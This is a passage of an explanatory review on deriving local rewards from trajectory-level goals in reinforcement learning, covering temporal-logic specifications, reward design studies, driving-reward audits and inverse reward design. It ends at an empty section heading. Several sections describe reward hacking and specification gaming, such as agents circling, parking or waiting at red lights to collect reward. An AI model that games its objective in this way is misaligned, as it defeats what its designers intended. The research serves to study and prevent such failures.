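# Inferring local rewards from global task objectives in reinforcement learning

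## Local rewards, returns and goals that concern a whole trajectory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have trained robots, game-playing programs and industrial controllers this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the user must define a reward function that encourages the desired behaviour.

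A reward scores a single step, but people's goals usually concern the whole trajectory. For example, a warehouse robot should collect a parcel and then bring it to the dock, always staying out of the loading lane. Whether it succeeds depends on the whole sequence of steps. A line of research going back at least to 2014 therefore tries to derive the step rewards automatically from a statement of the goal.

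### The basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent normally does not know $P$; it can only act and observe the resulting state.

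A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. (Some authors let the policy consult everything that has happened so far, which will matter shortly.) Following a policy produces a trajectory,

$$\tau = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}, s_N .$$

An episode is one run from the starting state to a stopping point, after which the environment resets and the agent tries again. Some tasks have no stopping point and need separate treatment.

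A local reward is a number paid for one step:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The function $R$ has three inputs, the current state, the action and the next state. Where the agent was ten steps earlier can make no difference to it, unless the state itself contains a record of that. The return adds the rewards up along the trajectory:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t .$$

Here the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum of the rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Over an endless run, any discount below 1 keeps the sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded. The environment and the policy may both involve chance, so learning algorithms try to maximize the average return over many runs, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)]$, called the value of the policy.

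### What people want of a trajectory

The designer's wish for the whole run, the global objective, can take several forms. It may be a yes-or-no property: either the robot visited the targets in order and hit nothing, or it did not. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, set this up with a labelling function $L(s)$, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "at A" or "door open". A property $\varphi$ is then a set of acceptable sequences of labels, and a designer who writes it in a formal language such as temporal logic has a specification. The worth of a policy is its satisfaction probability,

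$$J_\varphi(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\tau \models \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}(\tau \models \varphi)\big],$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means "the trajectory meets the property" and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when that is true and 0 when it is false. In plain words, it is the share of runs that succeed. A policy with satisfaction probability 0.9 fails one run in ten, and the number is the same whether those failures are near misses or disasters.

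Alur and colleagues give two practical reasons for stating goals this way. People find it more natural to write "always avoid obstacles and reach targets in this specified order" than to assign a reward to each step. Anyone can also check whether the learned policy meets the specification without looking at the rewards.

Other objectives come as a score at the end of the run, such as the points in a game or the yield of a chemical batch. A yes-or-no property is the special case where the score can only be 1 or 0. Some problems combine the two. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* treats one where the agent should maximize an external reward, but only among the policies most likely to satisfy the property.

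A goal can also be described in words, such as "Open the cabinet door", but an algorithm cannot compute a number from the description until a person or a language model has turned it into code. *R^2E* (2026) compares several systems that write reward code automatically, including one that starts from such descriptions. One of the baselines in that comparison rewards the agent only when it completes the task, so the description must be accompanied by a coded test that measures success as a yes-or-no property.

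### The assumption that return and goal agree

A reinforcement learning algorithm knows nothing of $\varphi$. It raises $V(\pi)$. Whoever trains an agent in the hope of achieving a goal is therefore assuming that a policy with the highest return is also one that meets the goal. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, put the problem clearly. They point out that the assumption is implicit in the whole approach, that most control objectives are properties of entire trajectories, and that meeting them with local rewards takes a "tedious, manual and error-prone process". Their illustration is a system that should reach one region and then another. A reward meant to steer it towards the right region would have to depend on whether it has already been to the first. (Their own remedy comes later.)

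The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the name "reward hypothesis" to the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, and work out which conditions those preferences must satisfy for a reward on single steps to represent them. They neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives examples of tasks that no reward on single steps captures.

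The hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists, while the working assumption is that the reward the designer wrote down is suitable. The assumption could fail for a task even if the hypothesis holds, because the designer may have chosen the wrong reward function.

### A robot on seven cells

A small example illustrates the failure and will also help explain the methods. A robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, where cell 0 is A and cell 6 is B. It starts at cell 3. On each step it can move one cell left or right, or stay put. Moves are deterministic, and pushing against either end leaves the robot where it is. Each episode lasts 12 steps, in which the robot must visit A and then B. The quickest route takes 3 steps to A and 6 more to B, which leaves 3 steps to spare.

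Suppose the designer reasons that A and B are the places that matter and pays +1 after every step that ends in either of them. With no discount, some possible runs come out like this:

| Run | Cells after each step | Return | Task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 2, 1, 0, then 0 nine more times | 10 | No |
| Go to B and stay there | 4, 5, 6, then 6 nine more times | 10 | No |
| Visit A, then B, then wait in B | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | Yes |
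| Wait at the start, then visit A and B | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | Yes |

Any run that completes the task has at least seven steps that end in the cells between A and B, two on the way out and five on the way across. These steps give no reward, which leaves at most five rewarded steps. A robot that stays in A gets ten, so the policy with the highest return has a satisfaction probability of zero.

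Discounting does not help, because no run can reach A or B before the third step and the parked robot earns the full reward on every step from then on. No other run can earn a higher return at any discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, parking earns a return of about 5.28, and the best run that completes the task earns about 3.10.

The flaw is in the reward, not the learning algorithm. A perfect algorithm would reliably produce the parked robot, while a poor one might find the right behaviour for a while before further training removed it. The designer's reasoning is not especially foolish either, since experienced engineers have written rewards with the same kind of flaw for real systems.

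### What an automatic method must deliver

A method that takes the goal and returns rewards should do better than the +1 scheme. To begin with, its rewards must be computable step by step, from what is available at that step. This sounds trivial and isn't. Bowling and colleagues describe a recipe that turns any score for histories into step rewards: if $u(h)$ is the score of the history so far, pay for each new transition $t$ the change it makes,

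$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. Summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and the final score remains (less the score of an empty history, which is the same for everyone). The goal and the undiscounted return agree perfectly. The trouble is that this reward depends on the entire history, so in general the agent cannot compute it from its latest observation, and a machine with limited memory may not be able to compute it at all. For the robot in the corridor the recipe would pay 1 on the step that reaches B after a visit to A. To pay correctly, something has to remember whether the robot has been to A. So does the robot itself, which must go left from cell 3 at first and right when it comes back.

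Some proposals fail this requirement in practice. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) criticizes an earlier method that grades how well a run satisfies a formula, because the grade can be computed only at the end of the run and is therefore little use on long tasks. The construction must also work without the transition probabilities $P$, which the agent does not have.

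The second requirement is that maximising the rewards achieves the objective. Alur and colleagues give an exact version. Write $\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, R)$ for the policies with the highest return in the process $\mathcal{M}$, and $\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi)$ for those with the highest satisfaction probability. A translation from $\varphi$ to $R$ is "optimality preserving" if

$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, R) \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi)$$

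for every possible choice of the transition probabilities. In other words, whatever the environment turns out to be like, a best policy for the rewards is a best policy for the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the same condition for tasks that run forever. The +1 scheme violates it in the very first environment one tries.

The condition doesn't guarantee success, because even the best policy for the goal might succeed only 60% of the time if the environment allows nothing better. It also covers only policies that are exactly optimal, and training usually stops short of that. Alur and colleagues separately consider whether nearly optimal policies for the rewards are also nearly optimal for the goal, a property they call robustness of the translation.

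Finally, the rewards must be informative enough to learn from. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* calls the last two requirements "faithful" and "effective". A translation should be faithful, so that more reward means a higher probability of meeting the objectives, and effective, so that learning quickly arrives at the best behaviour. Researchers prove faithfulness but mostly measure effectiveness, for which the evidence is more mixed.

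### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest faithful reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. It is sparse because almost every step gives a reward of 0. A dense reward gives information on most steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines the density of a reward as the fraction of possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and calls the reward sparse when that fraction is above zero but far below one, without setting a threshold. The corridor has 21 transitions (seven cells, three actions), and 6 end in A or B, so the +1 scheme has a density of about 0.29.

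The drawback of a sparse reward is easiest to see with a robot that has learned nothing yet and picks among its three actions at random. Of the $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible action sequences, about 60% touch A or B at least once and so earn something under the +1 scheme, but only 638, roughly one in 830, visit A and then B in time. Even in this seven-cell corridor, a reward for completing the task would stay at zero for hundreds of episodes at a stretch.

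How much an agent learns from a reward given only for full success depends on how often it succeeds by luck before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training runs in which video-generating models received a reward only for fully solving a visual puzzle. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over a thousand training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%, because the algorithm had almost no successes to compare with the failures.

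In other cases, a sparse reward only slows learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. The sparse reward was −1 for each step and +100 at the target, so every step before the target received the same reward, whichever way the agent turned the crystal. That agent learned more slowly than one with a dense reward but reached the same performance by the end of training. The comparison covers one class of crystals and five training runs, so it is probably weak evidence on its own.

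Reward density is also a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small maze with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. Density rose slightly, but random exploration found the exit less often. In a second experiment, several agents had to cross laser beams that their teammates blocked for them, and the original game gave no reward for crossing. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and delayed it by zero to four steps. Density was the same for every delay, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter. Both experiments used grid worlds, but they suggest that designers of a method should focus less on how many steps are rewarded than on how closely each reward follows the progress that earned it.

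When a sparse reward makes learning too slow, engineers usually write a denser one by hand. According to *RDA* (2026), the official rewards in ManiSkill, a current robot benchmark, typically combine distance terms with success bonuses, while those in HumanoidBench, another, add up components for balance, object tracking and closeness to the goal. These rewards are strong baselines that took considerable expert work. But adding such terms can break faithfulness. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance terms may bias the agent towards inferior strategies or create artificial local optima, where it settles because every small change in behaviour lowers its return. The reward for standing in A was meant as a hint of this kind, but a robot that collects it stays there and never goes to B.

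## How hand-written rewards produce unintended behaviour

Engineers rarely get a reward right at the first attempt. They pick terms, such as progress, speed and a penalty for collisions, and give each a weight. Then they train an agent, watch what it does, change whatever seems to have caused the bad behaviour, and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners about the last reward they had designed, and 92% had used trial and error. They then tested how well the process works.

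### Thirty designers and one small task

The test used a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the task exactly, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it.

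Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities, 17 of them PhD students, all with research experience or an in-depth course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Almost all (97%) added hints to the reward that the task did not need.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy and comparing that policy's score with the score of the best policy for the exact reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had misstated the task in at least one layout. Poor learning cannot explain these failures, because the check involved no learning.

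The participants had to think aloud, and their comments suggest a cause. Most (83%) chose the numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. One participant gave 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on step after step there, while walking to the food risks steps at −1. The +1 scheme in the corridor failed in the same way, because the designer judged the cells one at a time and forgot that rewards add up. Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation.

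The study also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one algorithm but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a better one. "Better" meant that the discarded reward produced 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is only four steps per episode, and a discarded reward had to meet the threshold with just one algorithm, so 68% is probably an overestimate. Some gaps were much larger, though. One participant discarded a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with one algorithm and submitted one that produced 1,031.

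A larger computational experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, and the rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In this task, how well a reward works with one algorithm is a poor predictor of how well it works with another. These results come from a single small grid world, but there is no obvious reason to expect rewards to transfer better in larger tasks.

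### Eight checks on published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) collects 19 peer-reviewed publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely examines the rewards in ten of them, usually with help from the original researchers. It proposes eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

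| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | Clearly present in 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A worse run with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving still pays | None of 9 demands safer driving than that of a drunk US teenager |
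| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that raise the return | No blatant case; one race car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made to help the agent learn | Reported by all 8 teams that described their process |
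| Incomplete description | No published discount, step length or stopping rule | 9 of 10 |

Presumably everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route. The reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the drive that ends in a crash receives a reward of 501 and the parked car receives 0.

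The best policy under this reward still completes the drive, which earns 1,003. But every trained policy is imperfect, and the reward ranks a car that crashes halfway on every trip above a car that stays at home.

Two of the nine rewards put the parked car first, and for these the useful question is how many crashes they would accept. Suppose a policy completes the drive with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked earn the same average return when

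$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection where other objects may block the view. It paid −0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assumed a four-second crossing, or 20 steps, which gives a return of 0.8 for success. A crash halfway gives −10.1. A car that sits out the 20-second limit gets −1. Therefore

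$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835 .$$

Under this reward, a policy that crashes on about one crossing in six scores the same as not driving. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this policy has one collision every 0.11 km. On the same assumptions, a designer who wanted at least 1,000 km between collisions would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 90,000.

These figures depend on estimated route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter. But the gap is far too large for these assumptions to explain. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 are estimated to.

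The penalties are low because an agent that has not yet learned to drive crashes constantly, and it would quickly learn never to move if each crash carried a penalty of 90,000. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training. They object to leaving the penalty low for good, because it would then reflect the agent's early incompetence rather than how much safety the task requires.

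### Rewards the agent can collect again and again

In the oldest well-known case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer but not penalising it for moving away. The agent rode in circles. If the goal is far off, half of each lap around a circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle about 20 metres closer and is rewarded, while the other half is not penalised. Penalising movement away from the goal removes the net gain from each lap, and a later section shows how to do that in general. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that looped in place to collect points instead of finishing the race.

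Modern driving agents find the same kind of loophole. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) trained policies in the CARLA simulator with the reward from Roach, a popular earlier driving agent. That reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward on every step. Lights in CARLA tend to stay red much longer than green, so some policies stayed put when the light turned green and waited for the next red.

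This habit eventually disappeared in many of the training runs, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because this made the light more likely to turn red before the car arrived. A designer who checked only whether the car got through the junction would have missed the slower approach.

### Standing still to avoid costs

Training can fail to find the best policy for a reward, even when that policy is the intended one. Suppose the corridor robot gets 1 for visiting A and then B, and loses 0.05 for every attempted move. The task takes nine moves, so completing it gives a return of 0.55, while standing still gives 0. But an untrained robot that picks its actions at random attempts about eight moves per episode, losing 0.4, and succeeds about once in 830 episodes. Almost any change that makes it move less raises its return, and if it follows those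 changes it ends up standing still, which is a local optimum of this reward.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied this problem in simulated robots. They split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part that penalises such things as jerky motion and wasted effort:

$$r_w = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{behaviour}} .$$

A robot arm can avoid every behaviour penalty by not moving. To address this, a two-stage curriculum first trains the agent without the penalties ($w = 0$) until its task reward stops improving, then gradually raises the penalty weight $w$ to its intended value. The algorithm stores the task reward and the penalties separately, so it can reuse early experience as $w$ changes.

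On four robot-arm tasks with $w = 0.25$, the average success rate was 62.1% with ordinary training and 97.6% with the curriculum. For a mobile robot driving to a goal, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The most telling result is from a task where a simulated finger spins an object. Training ended on the same full reward with or without the curriculum, but one algorithm reached 0.44 of that reward without it and 0.83 with it, so ordinary training had missed a far better policy for the same reward. Each result rests on only three training runs, though the finger result hardly varied between them.

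The curriculum did not always help. In a swimming task, one of the two algorithms earned less of the full reward with the curriculum than without it (0.38 against 0.51, with wide variation between runs). According to Freitag and colleagues, such drops occur mostly where the agent learns little of the task and exploits the behaviour terms instead. The reward itself is flawed if an agent earns more by skipping the task.

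### Badly set weights

With a penalty of 0.05 per move in the corridor, standing still is a trap that can keep the robot from learning the best policy. Once the penalty exceeds one ninth, about 0.11, the penalties for nine moves add up to more than the reward of 1, so standing still becomes the best policy and a better learning algorithm can't help. The robot stands still in both cases, so a designer may wrongly blame the algorithm in the second case and waste a lot of time trying to improve it.

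Freitag and colleagues encountered this problem with their mobile robot. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, plus smaller rewards on each step for keeping to a reference speed, accelerating gently and staying near a planned path. When they included the goal reward in the weighted sum with $w = 0.5$, its value fell to 5. The robot could then earn more by collecting the step rewards and ignoring the goal. They moved the goal reward outside the sum so that the weight would not reduce it.

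The sign of the step rewards also affects what the agent learns. Freitag and colleagues scaled theirs to run from −1 to 1, because with a range from −1 to 0 the robot might learn to crash immediately, ending the episode to avoid further penalties. Positive step rewards can instead lead the agent to prolong the episode to collect more of them, and one of their baseline agents did prefer slightly longer episodes.

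They also tried target weights of 0.5 and 0.75 on the robot-arm tasks. The curriculum still helped at 0.5, but at 0.75 success was close to zero with or without it. A good training method widens the range of weights that work, but the designer still has to choose one within that range.

### Situations the designer did not test

A reward can work in every setting the designer tries and fail in others. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 11 of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. The program picked a new layout at random each time a participant trained an agent, so a participant who happened to see only easy layouts had no sign that anything was wrong.

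Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot does well in tests on grass and dirt, but later encounters lava. The engineer never considered lava, so her reward gives it no meaningful value, and the robot may take the shortest route to the target, which runs through the lava.

When designers tune a reward by trial and error, they fix the misbehaviour they see, so the remaining flaws tend to be ones their tests could not reveal. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in published driving rewards, and they suspect that the designers had already noticed and patched any.

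### A formal definition of reward hacking

DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes all of it to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. This explanation fits the parked robot in the corridor, but it fits the local optima less well, because in those cases the policy that maximises the reward is the right one.

Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed one in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take the reward that the designer wrote and the reward that she should have written, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

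$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

A written reward and an intended reward are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the written return while lowering the intended one. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. The same comparison works when the intended score is a satisfaction probability. For example, under the +1 scheme in the corridor, switching from "visit A, then B, then wait in B" to "park in A" raises the return from 5 to 10 and lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

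Their main result is that when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Policies that randomise can adjust these frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless the two sets of weights point in effectively the same direction, some small adjustment increases one sum and decreases the other. A reward that leaves out even a minor term is therefore hackable in principle. The condition is less strict for a finite set of policies, and useful unhackable pairs do exist.

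Unhackability is a much stricter requirement than the optimality-preserving condition of Alur and colleagues, which concerns only the best policies. The corridor reward with a penalty of 0.05 per move meets their condition in this environment because its best policy completes the task. But the reward is hackable, because switching from random moves to standing still raises the return from about −0.4 to 0 while lowering the chance of success from one in 830 to zero. An agent can make this switch partway through training. However, a reward counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists anywhere among the policies, and training may never come near it.

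Whether an agent learns to exploit a flawed reward depends partly on how capable it is. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the size of the agent's network, its training time and the precision of its actions and observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the intended one. In some cases the intended reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on a weaker agent would not have predicted the drop.

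### A simple reward that follows the metric

One reply to all this is to write better rewards by hand. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms in the Roach reward with a single one, the percentage of the route that the car completes on each step:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T .$$

Here $RC_t$ is the progress made on step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ equals 1 when the car obeys a soft rule such as the speed limit, and is smaller when it doesn't. A collision or another serious infraction ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and red-light violations and 0 otherwise. A route contains only 100 points of progress, and waiting at a light earns none. The reward closely follows the benchmark's metric, the driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

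They compared the two rewards using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and two mini-batch sizes, meaning the number of recorded steps that go into each update of the network. The driving scores, out of 100 and averaged over five training runs, were:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

At the usual mini-batch size of 256, the simple reward did worse, as earlier researchers had found, because it gives the agent less guidance. At 1,024, the agent with the Roach reward fell into another local optimum and did not drive at all on many routes, which kept its position and direction scores high. The simple reward did not have this local optimum. Large mini-batches also let many computers collect data in parallel, and the agent with the simple reward scored 64 after 300 million training steps.

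The new agent scored 64, against 22 for Jaeger and colleagues' reproduction of Roach. Little of that gap comes from the reward alone, since the new agent also had about 30 times as much data, better settings and a wider view of the road. The fair comparison of the rewards is 38 against 34, a modest gain. The simple reward helped mainly by making the larger training run possible. A planner made of hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, although it had advance information about the test scenarios.

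The simple reward also inherits the metric's priorities. Under the formula, a car that breaks no soft rule and crashes halfway scores 49 (50 points for progress minus a penalty of 1), while a parked car scores 0. The reward would therefore fail the check of Knox and colleagues, as the older rewards did. The penalty is deliberately low, because a higher one would penalize the agent early in training for starting to drive. CARLA also counts it against the agent when another car hits it from behind, so a reward based on the metric penalizes the agent for other drivers' mistakes.

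Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward when they moved to another simulator, nuPlan. Episodes there always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and once it had finished, the agent had no reason to avoid a crash. They added a constant bonus for every step survived. The agent then scored about 91 out of 100, the best result among the learned planners they compared and slightly below the best rule-based one.

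The approach also needs a metric that already splits into steps, such as distance along a route. The next section covers goals that don't split this way, like "visit A and then B".

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers will keep making mistakes. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of its task. It interprets that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward.

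The method describes a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how much grass it crosses, and a reward is a set of weights on those features. Let $w^*$ be the weights that the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ the weights that she wrote, and $\tilde M$ the environment she wrote them for. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

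$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big) .$$

The expectation is the true reward an agent earns in $\tilde M$ when it follows the written weights, and $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate $w^*$ given the written weights. If $\tilde M$ contained no lava, weights that penalise lava and weights that ignore it produce the same behaviour there, so the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other. The agent is therefore sure about dirt and grass but unsure about lava. A risk-averse planner then avoids routes that would be terrible under some of the plausible weights.

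An exact calculation is infeasible because it would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses a sample of alternative rewards. Another computes how an agent would behave in $\tilde M$ under the written reward and treats that behaviour as a set of expert demonstrations. The more competent the designer is assumed to be, the larger this set is.

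The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, with lava in the test maps but not in the training maps. An agent that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while an agent using inverse reward design went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave different readings, so that some cells registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The literal agent went to those cells, while the inverse reward design agent chose a cell that registered as the target on both. In harder versions, the designer had built no lava detector, and the inverse reward design agent still avoided lava by reasoning from the raw observations.

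The method only addresses situations that the designer did not test. It also makes the agent cautious about anything new, so a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid a harmless patch of unfamiliar gravel. And it assumes that the written reward works well at least in the environment it was written for. Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for the general idea, because many of their participants wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout, and an agent that treated one of those as good evidence would misjudge what its designer wanted.

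## Goals that no reward on the current state can express

The designers in the last section could have chosen better rewards, but for some goals no better reward exists as long as the reward and the policy depend only on the current state. In the corridor, for example, the robot must leave cell 3 to the left at first and to the right on its way back, so a policy that always makes the same move there never completes the task. Random moves help a little. The best policy that depends only on the cell goes left or right from cells 1, 2 and 3 with roughly even chances and finishes in time in just under 4% of episodes, so no reward can raise the success rate above that.

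If the robot has a clock and every move succeeds, "left for three steps, then right" always works, and a reward can express it by giving 1 for being in A after step 3 and 1 for being in B after step 9. But if moves sometimes fail and leave the robot where it was, a robot in cell 1 after four steps may be on its way back from A, or two of its moves may have failed before it reached A. The cell and the time are the same in both cases. If the policy goes right, a robot that hasn't reached A fails the task. If it goes left, a robot that has already been to A wastes two of its spare steps and may run out of time if another move fails. To choose well, the robot also needs to know whether it has visited A.

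Tasks like this are common. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention patrols, where a robot must keep returning to several regions, and tours, where it must visit regions in a fixed order.

### Why a reward on the state never calls for memory

Suppose the corridor run has no time limit and the designer uses a discounted reward on the cell. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest average return the agent can get from state $s$ if it takes action $a$ first. It satisfies

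$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Nothing on the right depends on how the agent came to be in $s$. An action that is best in $s$ is therefore best whatever happened before, and an agent that settles on one best action for each state has an optimal policy. That policy is deterministic and memoryless. In the corridor it makes the same move from cell 3 every time, so it never visits both ends. Whatever reward the designer puts on the cells, at least one optimal policy fails on every run, although a robot with a memory could always succeed. No such reward can meet the optimality-preserving condition from the first section. (With a 12-step limit, the number of steps left acts as part of the state, which is why the clock helped.)

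Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each set is defined by a list of best actions for each state, and contains every policy that uses only listed actions, in any mixture. The designer can make any such set optimal by giving listed actions a reward of 0 and the rest −1. A reward can therefore single out any deterministic memoryless policy, provided the designer already knows it, but cannot single out a policy that mixes actions. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then so is always playing rock.

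### Three kinds of task

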